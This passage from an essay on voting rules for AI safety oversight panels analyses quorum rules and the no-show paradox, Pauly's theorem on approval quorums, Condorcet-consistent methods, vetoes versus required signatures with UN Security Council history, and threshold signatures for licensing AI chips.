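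Reed's manual has a stricter rule for boards, such as referees, that the law appoints to exercise judgment on a single subject. All members must be present, although a majority can decide. This seems to suit a safety panel because everyone hears the evidence, but it gives a panel of seven a quorum of seven, so any member can stop a release by missing the meeting.

### Four objections on a panel of experts

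Pauly, writing about referendums, gives four reasons for avoiding rules that produce the paradox. Some apply better than others to a small group of experts.

When members can block a release by staying away, absences become hard to interpret. A chair can ask an absent overseer for an explanation, which nobody can do with a million voters. But a member who stayed away to block a release has a motive to give a false excuse, such as a delayed train, and a panel loses more information than a referendum does. If the opponent in the opening example had stayed away, the minutes would show three votes in favour, four absences and no objections. The developer might conclude that it should pick a better date, when one of the experts thinks the model is unsafe.

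Pauly also objects that voters have to predict how many others will vote on each side, and may get it wrong. The prediction is much easier for a panel of seven who can see each other's calendars, which weakens the objection about effort but also makes the tactic more practical. An opponent who stays at home expecting three colleagues to attend may still find that five did, and that the release passed by three votes to two when a no vote would have stopped it.

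The third reason, that a rule should lead people to vote for what they want, is stronger for experts than for the public. A panel's votes are meant to be evidence about whether a model is safe, and three yes votes out of three are much weaker evidence if opponents may have stayed away on purpose. We don't know whether overseers would do this, but voters apparently do. *Referendum Design, Quorum Rules and Turnout* (Aguiar-Conraria and Magalhães, 2008) found that attendance quorums raised abstention in European referendums by more than ten percentage points.

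Finally, Pauly wants rules to encourage participation, partly because low turnout makes a result seem less legitimate. But in Herrera and Mattozzi's model in *Quorum and Turnout in Referenda*, a quorum can reduce turnout so much that expected turnout would exceed the threshold only if there were no quorum. Public turnout has little to do with the legitimacy of an appointed panel, but attendance still matters there because an absent expert cannot question the developer's test results or change a colleague's mind.

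The calculations above treat the other members' votes as fixed, so they leave out persuasion. In the opening example, if the opponent persuades one of the three supporters to vote no, the vote ties and the release fails. If that supporter only abstains, the release still passes by two to one. Staying away is the surer way to block the release that day. But if the developer can bring the release back a week later, when a fourth supporter is free, the opponent may regret missing the chance to argue.

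### Breaking a quorum to protect a minority

An opponent's absence can look like a safeguard as well as a defect in the rule. Two or three overseers who are convinced that a release is dangerous may have no other way to stop it. An overseer who works for the developer may be willing to miss a meeting but afraid to vote no on the record. Members may also object to the meeting itself, perhaps because the safety report arrived only an hour before, and a no vote would wrongly suggest that they had reached a view on the model.

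Courts have had little sympathy for this defence. In *Ballin*, the Supreme Court quoted a New Hampshire judgment that a quorum requirement "was not intended to furnish a means of suspending the legislative power". But a legislature has to keep a government running, whereas a safety panel exists partly to stop training runs and releases. A week's delay forced by a minority of experts may be justified if it catches a mistake that the majority missed.

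An attendance quorum of four protects the minority only when a supporter happens to be missing, and even then the minority's members have to coordinate. If four supporters attend, they make up the quorum themselves, and the other three members can't block anything by leaving. Suppose there are four supporters and three opponents, and one supporter is ill. The release fails if all three opponents stay away, because the vote is invalid, or if all three attend, because the vote is tied. If only one or two attend, there is a quorum and the release passes by three to one or three to two.

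A higher quorum gives the minority more dependable protection. With an attendance quorum of six, any two members can block a release by staying away, but two absences through illness would also block it. The panel could give two opponents the same power by using a rejection quorum of six, under which a proposal fails if it gets two or more no votes. Laruelle and Valenciano prove that when this kind of quorum accompanies a majority of votes cast, an opponent can never do better than to vote no. The two opponents would have to vote no to block a release, and absence through illness would not count as an objection.

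This answers the argument for a minority block better than the argument for silence. A secret ballot could help overseers who fear retaliation, though on a panel of seven, others may still guess who voted no. The policy could also let members who have not had time to read the evidence postpone the vote once, for a fixed period. Both would let the minority use its power while attending the meeting.

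The defence also assumes that the minority is the cautious side. Suppose a training run is under way, and the policy lets it continue unless the panel votes to pause it. Three overseers who want a pause attend. A fourth, who thinks the concern is exaggerated, would lose three to one by attending, so they stay at home. The panel misses its quorum, and the run continues.

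## Whether blocking by default removes the paradox

Blocking by default removes the paradox if each absent member counts as a no vote, so that only a yes vote can help a proposal. The paradox remains if the rule instead blocks every proposal when the panel misses its quorum, because opponents then have a reason to stay away and prevent a quorum.

### When the panel misses its quorum

Pauly gives an example with five voters and a quorum of three. A proposal has two supporters and one opponent, who can block it only by not voting. This works only because missing the quorum blocks the proposal.

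Pauly also gives the reverse case, in which two voters oppose the proposal, two take no part, and the fifth is in favour. If the fifth votes yes, that vote completes the quorum and makes the rejection valid. The table shows what the fifth voter gains by staying away under three possible defaults.

| If the panel misses its quorum | Two yes votes, fifth voter opposed | Two no votes, fifth voter in favour |
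|---|---|---|
| The proposal fails | Staying away blocks it; voting no lets it pass | It fails either way |
| The proposal goes ahead | It passes either way | Staying away lets it pass; voting yes defeats it |
| Another body decides | Staying away gives the opponent a second chance | Staying away gives the supporter a second chance |

A developer might prefer the default in the middle row, under which a release goes ahead unless a valid vote rejects it. Suppose the panel of seven has an attendance quorum of four. If only three overseers attend and all vote no, there is no quorum and the release goes ahead. If a fourth attends and votes yes, the vote is valid and the panel rejects the release by three votes to one. This default makes it safe for opponents to attend but gives supporters a reason to stay away.

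Let Y, N and A again count the yes votes, no votes and abstentions of the members already present, and let q be the attendance quorum. Under this default, a supporter's yes vote defeats the proposal exactly when

Y + N + A = q − 1 and N − Y ≥ 1

When a missed quorum blocks the proposal, an opponent's vote can cause it to pass only if yes votes already lead by at least two. When a missed quorum lets the proposal go ahead, a supporter's vote can defeat it if no votes lead by just one, because a tie defeats the proposal. Three members can divide among yes, no and abstention in ten ways. Two of these create the paradox for an opponent under the blocking default, and four create it for a supporter under the default of going ahead.

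Laruelle and Valenciano proved that a supporter can never do better than to vote yes, but their model excludes rules of this kind because it assumes that a proposal fails if nobody votes for it. Here, a release can go ahead with three votes against and none in favour. A more obvious objection is that if each overseer attends half the time, a panel of seven misses a quorum of four at half its meetings, so half of all releases would go ahead whatever the members present thought.

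Sending the matter to another body, such as the developer's board, when there is no quorum can give both sides a reason to stay away. Suppose the board would approve the release with probability b. An opponent who finds three supporters at the meeting can stay away and reduce the probability of a release from 1 to b. A supporter who finds three opponents there can stay away and raise it from 0 to b, as in the Dutch local referendums. Both gain if b is strictly between 0 and 1. Blocking by default sets b to 0, so only the opponent gains, and going ahead by default sets b to 1, so only the supporter gains.

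Pauly's remedy for votes with this third outcome is to set a minimum for the winning side instead of for turnout. With a minimum of four on the panel of seven, four yes votes approve the release, four no votes reject it, and any other result sends it to the board. A supporter who attends and votes yes can no longer help the opponents reach their minimum. But some overseers may still have a reason to vote against their own view. Suppose an overseer favours the release but would rather the panel reject it than the board decide. If three colleagues have voted no and too few favour the release to approve it, this overseer should cast the fourth no vote.

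### Counting absence as refusal

With an approval quorum of q, a proposal passes if the yes votes (Y) outnumber the no votes (N) and Y ≥ q. If an overseer who would have been absent votes no instead, N rises by one and Y does not change. The majority becomes harder to reach and the quorum no easier, so a proposal that would have failed still fails. If the overseer votes yes instead, both conditions become easier to meet. An opponent therefore never does better by staying away than by voting no, and a supporter never does better than by voting yes.

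If three supporters attend and an opponent arrives late, the opponent's entry doesn't change the result under an approval quorum. The release is blocked if the quorum is four and passes if it is three.

Neither threshold creates the paradox, but they treat absence slightly differently. With an approval quorum of four, an absence has the same effect as a no vote. With an approval quorum of three, an absence has that effect when the panel checks for three yes votes, but not when it compares yes votes with no votes. A proposal with three yes votes, two no votes and two absences therefore passes, although it would fail if the two absentees had voted no.

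Laruelle and Valenciano worked out an opponent's best action under each combination of majority and quorum. If the table lists more than one action, they have the same effect on the result.

| Rule | Best action for an opponent |
|---|---|
| Majority of votes cast, with or without an approval quorum | Vote no |
| Majority of members present, with or without an approval quorum | Vote no or abstain |
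| Majority of non-abstaining members, with or without an approval quorum | Vote no or stay away |
| Absolute majority | Vote no, abstain or stay away |
| Majority of votes cast or of members present, with an attendance quorum | Depends on what the others do |

A drafter can check any other yes-or-no rule by looking for a minimum that a no vote counts toward but an absence does not. The paradox cannot occur if the rule has no such minimum and no other condition that makes a no vote help the proposal more than an absence would.

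### Pauly's theorem

Pauly proved that approval quorums are the only rules that meet six conditions. The theorem covers votes with two possible outcomes and treats abstention and absence alike. Each condition is necessary, because some rule breaks it while meeting the other five. The names in the table are slightly simplified.

| Condition | Meaning | A rule that breaks only this condition |
|---|---|---|
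| Anonymity | The result depends on how many people vote each way, not on who they are | Everyone except one named member must vote yes |
| Majority | A proposal passes only if it has more yes votes than no votes | Approve everything |
| Unanimity | A proposal passes if everyone votes yes | Block everything |
| Decisiveness | Every vote ends in approval or refusal | Send some results to another body |
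| Quorum | If a proposal fails despite having more yes votes than no votes, it also fails when neither number is higher | Cap the number of no votes |
| Sincere voting | Supporters never do better than to vote yes, and opponents never do better than to vote no | Require a minimum number of votes cast |

The proof starts from the smallest number of yes votes with which any proposal can pass. Suppose that this number is three on the panel of seven, and that a proposal passes with three yes votes and none against. Under the sincere voting condition, extra yes votes cannot make a proposal fail, so it must also pass with four or five yes votes and none against.

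A result of four votes to three must pass. If it failed, it would fail despite a majority, and the quorum condition would require three to nil to fail too, since three to nil has fewer votes on each side. But three to nil passes. The same argument covers every result with at least three yes votes and a majority. No result with fewer than three yes votes can pass, because three was the smallest number, and no result without a majority can pass either. The rule is therefore an approval quorum of three. The argument works the same way for any other starting number.

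An approval quorum of one is just a majority of votes cast, so a panel can also avoid the paradox by having no quorum. A larger approval quorum avoids the paradox too, and it has the advantage of preventing one or two members from approving a release by themselves.

A critic of the theorem could reasonably reject the quorum condition. In Pauly's example of a rule that violates it, a proposal needs a majority, at least q yes votes and at most q no votes. If q is two, a release passes on the panel of seven with four votes to two but fails with four to three. The quorum condition rules this out because, if four to three fails despite a majority, four to two must fail as well. Yet a safety panel may have good reason to let a third objection stop a release, and the rule gives nobody a reason to stay away. The condition also excludes an ordinary two-thirds requirement, under which four to two passes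 and four to three fails.

The theorem therefore shows that approval quorums are the only cure if a majority can lose only because it has too few votes. Pauly accepts that rules that don't meet this condition might seem reasonable in some contexts. Anonymity is also open to question if some overseers have vetoes. Because the model does not distinguish abstention from absence, it leaves out the rule that requires a majority of non-abstaining members, which also avoids the paradox.

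### Adding an attendance quorum

A panel with an approval quorum may still want many members present to question the evidence. Suppose it requires four yes votes and five members present. If four supporters attend and no one else does, the release fails because the panel is one member short. If an opponent then arrives and votes no, both requirements are met and the release passes by four votes to one.

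Adding an attendance quorum to an approval quorum is either redundant or harmful, though it looks like an extra safeguard. If the attendance quorum is no higher than the approval quorum, any proposal with enough yes votes already has enough members present. If it is higher, and at least three, a proposal can fail with unanimous support because the meeting is one member short, yet pass if an opponent also attends.

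If approval requires four yes votes and five members present, an opponent on this panel has no reason to vote no. Four yes votes cannot be outvoted by the other three members, so a vote against never blocks a proposal and sometimes completes the quorum. Suppose again that each of the other six overseers attends with probability 0.8 and, if present, votes yes with probability 0.7. The release passes 46% of the time if the opponent attends and votes no, and 40% of the time if the opponent stays away.

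Pauly discusses a very similar rule, called C′, which requires yes votes from more than half of all voters and also a minimum number of votes cast. It meets a weaker standard of strategy-proofness, under which each voter only needs an action that is always best. That action is voting yes for a supporter and staying away for an opponent. A consultant could therefore correctly call such a rule strategy-proof even though every opponent has a reason to miss every meeting. Reviewers of an approval policy should ask whether voting no is always a best action for an opponent, not just whether an opponent has some action that is always best.

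Requiring a majority of non-abstaining members has the same weakness if the panel adds a high attendance quorum. With a quorum of five, a proposal fails with four yes votes and three absences, but passes if one of the absent members attends and votes no. Laruelle and Valenciano discarded this combination because it makes an absence more damaging to a proposal than a no vote.

One alternative is to count only members who vote yes or abstain towards the quorum of five. An opponent could then attend without helping the release. But this rule would block a release that the full panel supported by four votes to three, because at most two members could be absent or opposed. A less drastic solution is to let members vote only if they have attended the hearing or watched a recording of it. With an approval quorum of four, at least four members would then have heard the evidence before any release,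 and nobody could help or harm a proposal by completing an attendance quorum.

### Objections that go unrecorded

Under an absolute majority rule, opponents get the same result whether they vote no, abstain or stay away. On a seven-member panel, a release passes if four members support it and fails if only three do, regardless of how the others act. Opponents who are busy, or who do not want to annoy the developer, may therefore decide not to come. Their absence does not change the result, but the minutes may not record any objections.

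A lower approval quorum gives opponents more reason to attend. With a threshold of three, a no vote can turn a 3–2 majority into a tie. At 80% attendance and with the same chance of a yes vote as before, in about 12% of cases an opponent's no vote blocks a release that would otherwise have passed, whereas this never happens with a threshold of four. But a threshold of three also lets three supporters approve a release while everyone else is away.

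If the panel prefers a threshold of four, it can require every member, including those who miss the meeting, to submit a vote and written reasons by a deadline. An objection and silence have the same effect on the count, so opponents have no tactical reason to withhold their objections. The developer would at least learn what opponents thought was wrong with the model.

### How the motion is worded

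As with an attendance quorum, the wording of the motion determines which side an approval quorum protects, because absent members help whoever wants the motion to fail.

Suppose that during a training run, three overseers want the run to continue, two want to halt it, and two are absent. With an approval quorum of four, a motion to continue the run fails because it gets only three yes votes, and the run stops. A motion to halt the run gets only two yes votes and also fails, so the run continues. Whoever drafts the motion therefore decides the outcome. If the panel votes on both motions, both fail, and the policy has to specify whether the run continues.

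The motion's wording matters much more with a high approval quorum. Suppose each of the seven members attends with probability 0.8, and 70% of those who vote want the run to continue. Under a majority of votes cast, the wording changes the outcome only in a tie, which happens about 10% of the time. That rises to about 12% with an approval quorum of three and about 31% with a quorum of four. The choice of motion therefore matters most under the rule that most fully counts absence as refusal.

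If the purpose is to stop risky runs when overseers are missing, the policy should end each run at fixed checkpoints unless the panel votes to continue it. The policy could also let any two overseers who become worried between checkpoints bring forward the next vote on continuing, so that they do not have to find four votes for a halt. Supporters of the run would have to gather the votes each time, though vacancies on the panel could then stop runs that nobody opposes.

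### Choosing among several outcomes

Overseers may have more choices than yes and no, such as approving a release with conditions or delaying it. An approval quorum does not prevent the paradox in these decisions, even if the panel makes them through a series of yes-or-no votes.

Suppose a developer proposes a release with conditions, such as limits on who may use the model. The panel votes first on removing the conditions and then on the release itself, with an approval quorum of four each time. Six overseers are present:

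- One wants an unconditional release and would accept a conditional one.
- Three want a conditional release and would rather refuse than release the model unconditionally.
- Two want to refuse, but would prefer an unconditional release to a conditional one because they think the conditions would create false confidence.

Everyone votes sincerely. The motion to remove the conditions gets three votes for and three against, so it fails. The conditional release then passes by four votes to two.

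Now a seventh overseer arrives, who also wants an unconditional release and would accept a conditional one. The motion to remove the conditions passes by four votes to three. But only two of the seven prefer an unconditional release to refusal, so the panel rejects the release by five votes to two. If the seventh overseer had stayed away, the panel would have released the model with conditions.

A majority of the seven overseers prefers an unconditional release to a conditional one, a majority prefers a conditional release to refusal, and a majority prefers refusal to an unconditional release. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century. When one option beats each of the others head to head, voting theorists call it the Condorcet winner, and many think a voting method should always choose it.

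Moulin (1988) proved in *Condorcet's principle implies the no show paradox* that, with three options, a method can always choose the Condorcet winner and still avoid the paradox. One such method is maximin with a fixed order for breaking ties. Members rank the options, and the winner is the one whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest. In the example with seven overseers, a conditional release loses to an unconditional one by one vote, while the other two options each lose a head-to-head contest by three votes. Maximin therefore chooses the conditional release, and still does if the seventh overseer stays away.

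Few other methods can do this. In *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates*, Brandt, Dong and Peters (2024) studied methods that always choose the Condorcet winner and give the same result when every ballot is duplicated. They proved that, with three options, such a method can avoid the paradox only if it always chooses from the maximin winners. Methods that eliminate options in rounds can also produce the paradox with three options, as in the election between Anna, Ben and Carla.

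#### Four options

Maximin can fail on a panel of seven once delay is added as a fourth option. Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016) proved this in *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving* with the following six ballots, applied here to a release.

| Number of overseers | First choice | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approve | Conditions | Refuse | Delay |
| 2 | Conditions | Refuse | Delay | Approve |
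| 2 | Delay | Approve | Conditions | Refuse |
| 1 | Refuse | Delay | Approve | Conditions |

A seventh overseer then arrives and ranks the options in the order approve, conditions, delay, refuse. The next table gives each option's worst head-to-head defeat before and after the seventh overseer arrives.

| Option | Worst defeat with six ballots | Worst defeat with seven ballots |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 4 votes, to delay | 3 votes, to delay |
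| Conditions | 2 votes, to approve | 3 votes, to approve |
| Delay | 2 votes, to refuse | 1 vote, to conditions and to refuse |
| Refuse | 4 votes, to conditions | 5 votes, to conditions |

With six ballots, conditions and delay tie. Suppose the panel's policy breaks the tie in favour of conditions. If the seventh overseer then votes, delay wins outright, even though this overseer prefers conditions to delay. The overseer's ballot ranks approval above conditions, which makes the worst defeat for conditions larger, and delay above refusal, which makes the worst defeat for delay smaller. Breaking the tie in favour of delay does not solve the problem, because a seventh overseer with exactly the opposite ranking, who most wants to refuse, would then cause the panel to approve the release with conditions.

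Moulin proved that, with at least four options and 25 voters, a voter can sometimes get a better result by staying away under any method that always chooses the Condorcet winner when there is one. Brandt and colleagues reduced the number of voters to 12. They translated the question into a very large set of logical conditions and used a SAT solver, a program that searches for a way to satisfy all the conditions at once. With 12 voters there is no way to do so, and the program's output led to a proof that people can check by hand. With four options and up to 11 voters, the program found a method that avoids the paradox, so 12 is the lowest possible number.

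The conclusion that a committee of up to 11 members choosing among up to four options need not worry about strategic abstention is too reassuring. It relies on a method that, for 11 voters, is a look-up table with 1,204,215 entries, and a panel is unlikely to adopt a rule that its members cannot apply or explain. Better-known rules fail with fewer voters. Maximin fails with seven, and the Kemeny rule, which looks for the ranking that agrees most with the ballots, fails with four.

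The failures can be extreme. *Condorcet's principle and the strong no-show paradoxes* (2014) covers votes with at least four options in which voters may rank some options equally. It finds that under every method that always chooses the Condorcet winner, an option can lose because a voter ranked it first, and an option can win because a voter ranked it last.

#### Methods that avoid the paradox

The six ballots above are strange if the four options form a scale from permissive to strict. For example, the overseer who most wants to refuse prefers outright approval to approval with conditions. Suppose instead that every overseer likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. The panel can then order the overseers' favourites from most permissive to strictest and choose the middle one, or the stricter of the middle two if the number is even. An extra overseer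 can only leave the result unchanged or move it towards their own favourite, so nobody gains by staying away. But delay may not belong on the scale, because overseers who think the evidence is already complete may rank it last, whether they want to approve or refuse.

The Borda count assigns points from rankings, so it does not need a scale. With four options, a first place earns three points, a second place two, a third place one and a last place none. An overseer always gives more points to the option they prefer, so their ballot cannot make a less-preferred option overtake it. With the six ballots above, conditions and delay have ten points each. The seventh overseer's ballot raises conditions to 12 and delay to 11, so conditions win. Moulin notes that scoring methods in general avoid the paradox.

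The drawback is that a points system can pass over an option that a majority prefers to every other. Brandt and colleagues, in their paper on three candidates, cite a seven-voter example by Fishburn that could arise on a safety panel as follows.

| Number of overseers | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Refuse | Conditional release | Unconditional release |
| 2 | Conditional release | Unconditional release | Refuse |
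| 1 | Conditional release | Refuse | Unconditional release |
| 1 | Unconditional release | Refuse | Conditional release |

Four of the seven members prefer refusal to a conditional release, and four prefer it to an unconditional release. But if a first place earns two points and a second place earns one, a conditional release gets nine points, refusal eight and an unconditional release four. The panel would release the model with conditions, although a majority would rather refuse. The same option wins under any points system that awards more for a first place than for a second, and more for a second than for a third.

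Borda counting also rewards insincere rankings. If the three overseers who most want to refuse rank a conditional release last instead of second, refusal wins with eight points, against seven for an unconditional release and six for a conditional one. Although these overseers no longer have a reason to stay away, they now have one to misstate their preferences, which makes their rankings less useful as evidence about the model.

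A safety panel probably should not use a voting method that can approve a model's release when a majority opposes it. A single yes-or-no vote on one complete package, with the conditions already fixed and an approval quorum in place, is safer. Overseers who hope for a better package later can attend and vote against this one without any risk that their attendance will help it pass. However, they lose the chance to choose among packages at the meeting, which gives more power to whoever drafts the package. If the developer drafts it, the overseers may want the right to propose their own.

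## Individual vetoes and required signatures

An approval quorum requires a certain number of yes votes, no matter which overseers cast them. A policy may instead give particular people the power to stop a proposal, as OpenAI does with vetoes over training runs. The holder of a **veto** stops a proposal by objecting, so silence lets it through. The holder of a **required signature** stops a proposal by not signing, so silence blocks it. The two powers have the same effect as long as everyone responds, which is probably why policies seldom distinguish them.

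### One overseer out of reach

Suppose three overseers have a say in a release: the developer's head of safety, an outside auditor and a government official. The developer asks for answers by noon on Monday. The head of safety and the auditor say yes, but the official is in hospital and hasn't seen the message.

If each overseer has a veto, the release goes ahead at noon because nobody has objected. If each overseer must sign, the release waits until the official recovers or somebody replaces them. Under a third possible rule, the remaining members decide, and their two yes votes approve the release. The table also covers cases in which the other two disagree or one of them abstains.

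| Answers from the other two | Each overseer has a veto | Every signature required | The remaining members decide by majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes and yes | Goes ahead | Blocked | Goes ahead |
| Yes and no | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked by a tie |
| Yes and an abstention | Goes ahead | Blocked | Goes ahead |

The first and last rules give the same results here only because so few members remain. If one member of a seven-member panel cannot be reached and the others vote five to one in favour, the release passes under a rule that requires a majority of the remaining members, but the single vote against blocks it if each member has a veto.

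An individual veto and a decision by the remaining members also differ in when an official loses their say. A veto lasts until the deadline, so an official who has been unreachable can still object if they respond in time. If the remaining members decide, somebody has to declare the official unreachable, and an objection after that comes too late. A developer with the power to make that declaration could exclude an official who is likely to object by deliberately calling the wrong number.

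Individual vetoes can let through a release that an unreachable overseer would have stopped, while required signatures can delay one that everybody would have approved. Suppose each of three overseers is unreachable 10% of the time and would object to 10% of releases, independently of the others and of whether they can be reached. All three would favour about 73% of releases. With vetoes, about 75% go ahead, including 2.5% to which an unreachable overseer would have objected. With required signatures, only 53% go ahead, and another 20% are delayed although all three overseers would have approved them. If every objection is justified, required signatures are the better choice only when a wrongly approved release does more than eight times as much harm as a needless delay. That may well be true of a dangerous model, but not of a minor update.

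### When everyone must sign

If all seven members of the panel must sign, a proposal passes only if Y = 7. This is an approval quorum equal to the whole panel, so by the argument in the previous section it cannot produce the no-show paradox. Any member who votes no, abstains or stays away blocks the proposal.

The drawback of requiring all seven signatures is that any one absence also blocks approval. If all seven signatories favour a release and each has an independent 80% chance of being reachable, they all sign only 21% of the time. If each has a 95% chance, that rises to only 70%.

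If every member has a veto instead, a proposal passes only if no one objects (N = 0). This rule also avoids the paradox, because an opponent can always block it by objecting. But an opponent who stays away gives up that power, whereas one whose signature is required can still block the proposal by not signing. If only some members have vetoes and the panel also has an attendance quorum, the paradox returns for members without a veto.

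A required signature also gives its holder more room to bargain than a veto does. An official who wants a concession on an unrelated matter can simply not sign, and the developer may not know whether the official has doubts about the model, wants something else or is away, whereas a veto holder has to object openly. But if the only condition is that nobody objects, a release can go ahead without anyone having read the safety report. A panel can prevent this by also requiring a minimum number of yes votes.

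### Giving silence a meaning

A policy can treat an overseer's silence at the deadline as consent or as refusal. If silence counts as consent, a required signature becomes a veto that expires at the deadline. The developer then gains from slowing the overseers down, and could send them a thousand pages of test results just before a holiday. If silence counts as refusal, opponents gain from delay and never have to explain themselves. Starting the clock only when an overseer confirms that the file is complete protects the overseer from a badly timed submission, but it lets an opponent stall by repeatedly reporting missing pages. A fixed number of extensions limits both tactics.

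International bodies often use a **silence procedure**, in which they send members a text and treat it as agreed unless somebody objects by a deadline. NATO, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe and the European Union's foreign policy bodies all have one. Parliaments handle routine business in a similar way, by unanimous consent, but only members who are present can object. Under a silence procedure, absent members can object too, provided they read the text before the deadline.

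The proposer gains from delay under a silence procedure, because a government still waiting for advice when the deadline passes is counted as agreeing. The procedure also puts pressure on a lone objector, whom the others may blame for obstruction. This pressure is useful for settling the wording of a joint statement, but less so on a safety panel, where the member with an unpopular doubt may be the one the others most need to hear from.

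Deputies and proxies reduce the gain from delay because someone else can answer for an absent overseer. A deputy studies the evidence and decides independently, while a proxy votes on the absent member's behalf, perhaps on instructions given before the hearing. If a deputy takes over automatically after two days, an opponent can't block a release for long by staying away. But a developer that expects the deputy to be more lenient may wait until the overseer is on holiday to submit the release. Proxies can also concentrate power. On the panel of seven, a chair who holds proxies from three absent members has four votes and can meet an approval quorum of four alone.

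An overseer who withdraws over a conflict of interest is available but must not answer. Under a veto this causes no difficulty, because silence lets the proposal through. Under a required signature, the withdrawal blocks the proposal until the panel appoints a replacement or stops requiring that overseer's signature, so opponents of the proposal gain if the replacement is slow. If the panel stops requiring the signature, the developer has a reason to allege conflicts of interest against its critics, so somebody other than the developer should rule on those allegations.

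### How the Security Council's signatures became vetoes

The United Nations Security Council is the best-known body with individual vetoes. It has 15 members, five of them permanent (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). Article 27 of the UN Charter, reproduced in the United Nations' *Voting System*, requires nine yes votes for any non-procedural decision, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". Read literally, this is an approval quorum of nine that includes five required signatures.

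*Voting on resolution 2504 (2020), on Syrian humanitarian access* (Sievers and Daws, 2020) reports that the future permanent members gave the same impression at the San Francisco conference of 1945. In private, they were still debating what a voluntary abstention should mean. In April 1946 the Soviet representative abstained on a resolution on Spain, saying that his no vote would make it impossible to adopt, and it passed. When Britain abstained on Indonesia the next year, the Security Council's president said it was now settled that "an abstention is not considered a veto", and no member challenged him.

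Some elected members objected later, when the Council recommended Israel's admission in March 1949 with a permanent member abstaining. They argued that the Council could not create principles that changed the Charter. But the practice was already well established. The United Nations' *Article 27*, a record of the Council's early voting practice, counts 64 apparently non-procedural decisions between 1946 and 1954 that passed with at least one permanent member abstaining. The International Court of Justice accepted the practice in 1971, saying that a permanent member that wants to stop a resolution "has only to cast a negative vote".

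The UN Security Council had 11 members until 1965 and needed seven yes votes to pass a resolution. Only six members were elected, so every resolution needed a yes from at least one permanent member. The Council now has ten elected members and needs nine yes votes, so the elected members can pass a resolution by themselves if no permanent member votes against it. In December 1973 the ten elected members passed a resolution on a Middle East peace conference while four permanent members abstained and China took no part. Read literally, the Charter seems to require yes votes from all five permanent members.

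The practice turned five required signatures into five vetoes without any change to the Charter's text. Sievers and Daws think that a stricter reading would have blocked the Council countless times. An overseers' policy requiring "the concurrence of the safety chief" for a release could change in the same way, and the first release that goes ahead after the safety chief says nothing may set the precedent.

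#### Disputes about who may veto what

Because vetoes do not apply to procedural matters, Security Council members have also disagreed about what counts as procedural. In May 1948 eight members voted to treat a draft resolution on Czechoslovakia as procedural and two voted against, one of them permanent. The president ruled that the permanent member's no vote was enough to make the draft open to a veto. Six members voted to overrule him, one too few. In September 1950 China, whose seat the Nationalist government held, cast the only vote against treating an invitation to the People's Republic of China as procedural, but the president ruled that it was procedural anyway. If overseers have vetoes only over "major" training runs, the policy needs to specify who decides which runs are major and whether a veto applies to that decision.

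The Charter also has a rule on conflicts of interest, which can take away a veto. In decisions on the peaceful settlement of disputes, a country that is party to the dispute must abstain. In 1946 the Soviet Union announced that it would vote against an Egyptian proposal about British troops in Greece. Other members replied that the proposal concerned a dispute, so neither the Soviet Union nor Britain could vote. The Soviet Union disagreed, and the Council avoided the question by accepting a statement from its president instead of voting on the proposal.

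### The Soviet absence of 1950

In January 1950 the Soviet Union demanded that the Council exclude the Nationalist representative of China. When the Council refused, the Soviet representative walked out and said his government would not recognise any decision in which the Nationalist took part. He stayed away until 1 August.

North Korea invaded South Korea on 25 June. The Council condemned the attack that day by nine votes to none, with Yugoslavia abstaining and the Soviet Union absent. Two days later it recommended that UN members help South Korea. That resolution received seven votes, the minimum required, while Yugoslavia voted against it and Egypt and India did not vote. On 7 July the Council established a unified command under the United States, again with seven votes. The Soviet Union could have vetoed all three resolutions if it had attended.

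The Soviet Union argued that the decisions were invalid because two permanent members, itself and the People's Republic of China, were absent. It regarded the People's Republic as the rightful holder of China's seat, so it also rejected the Nationalist vote for the resolution of 27 June, which left only six valid votes. Other members answered that an absence was not a no vote, that the Council's practice was to treat it as an abstention, and that all the permanent members present had concurred. The practice had a precedent from 1946, when the Council took decisions on Iran without the Soviet representative. Those who defended it at the time pointed out, among other things, that the Council had no quorum rule.

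If the Charter had required the signatures of all five permanent members, the Soviet boycott would have prevented the Council from making any substantive decision for more than six months. Because the Charter gave them vetoes instead, the Soviet Union could not block the resolutions while it was absent, which is the reverse of the no-show paradox.

Taking the veto away from absent members is attractive for a safety panel because it gives opponents a reason to attend. The Soviet Union lost its veto this way in the UN Security Council in 1950, but it stayed away on purpose and could have returned at any time. An overseer who was ill would also lose the veto, because the Council's practice does not distinguish between deliberate and unavoidable absence.

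### Signatures that a machine can check

A machine can be set to act only when it has enough signatures, whereas people can argue about what an absence means, as they did in 1950. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes the basic tool, a pair of keys, one private and one public. The holder of the private key signs a message with it, and anybody with the public key can check who signed.

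A **threshold signature** divides the power to sign among several people. *FedPoP* (2025) describes schemes in which n people hold keys and at least k of them must take part to produce one valid signature. With n = 7 and k = 4, any four of the seven overseers can sign.

A secret can be split among three overseers so that any two can recover it. Suppose the secret is 5, and a designer draws the line y = 5 + 3x. Each overseer receives one point on the line as a share: (1, 8), (2, 11) or (3, 14). Any two of them can draw the line and see that it crosses x = 0 at y = 5. One overseer alone learns nothing about the secret, because a line through a single point can cross x = 0 at any value. To require k people instead of two, the designer uses a curve that takes k points to determine. Real systems use very large numbers and a different kind of arithmetic. The overseers need not reveal the secret,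 even to each other, because each uses a share to produce part of a signature and software combines the parts.

A threshold signature works like a machine-enforced approval quorum with no attendance count, but it does not require a majority of votes cast. If three signatures are required from the panel of seven, three overseers can authorise a release while the other four object in writing, which an approval quorum of three would not allow.

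Setting k above half the panel solves this problem and also guards against conflicting orders. With k = 3, three overseers could sign an order to continue a training run while three others sign an order to end it, and both orders would be valid. With k = 4, any two groups of four share at least one member, so valid orders can conflict only if somebody signs both.

The schemes in *FedPoP* also hide which members signed. This may protect an overseer from retaliation, but makes it harder to hold anyone responsible for a bad decision. A panel that needs a record can collect separate signatures from named members instead, or keep its own minutes.

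### Proposals to license AI chips

Several proposals would apply these signatures to the chips that train AI models. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes offline licensing, in which cryptographic keys act as temporary passwords that let a chip perform a set amount of computation. The chip then shuts down or slows until its operator obtains another licence. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls this a "controllable pause button" for governments or international bodies.

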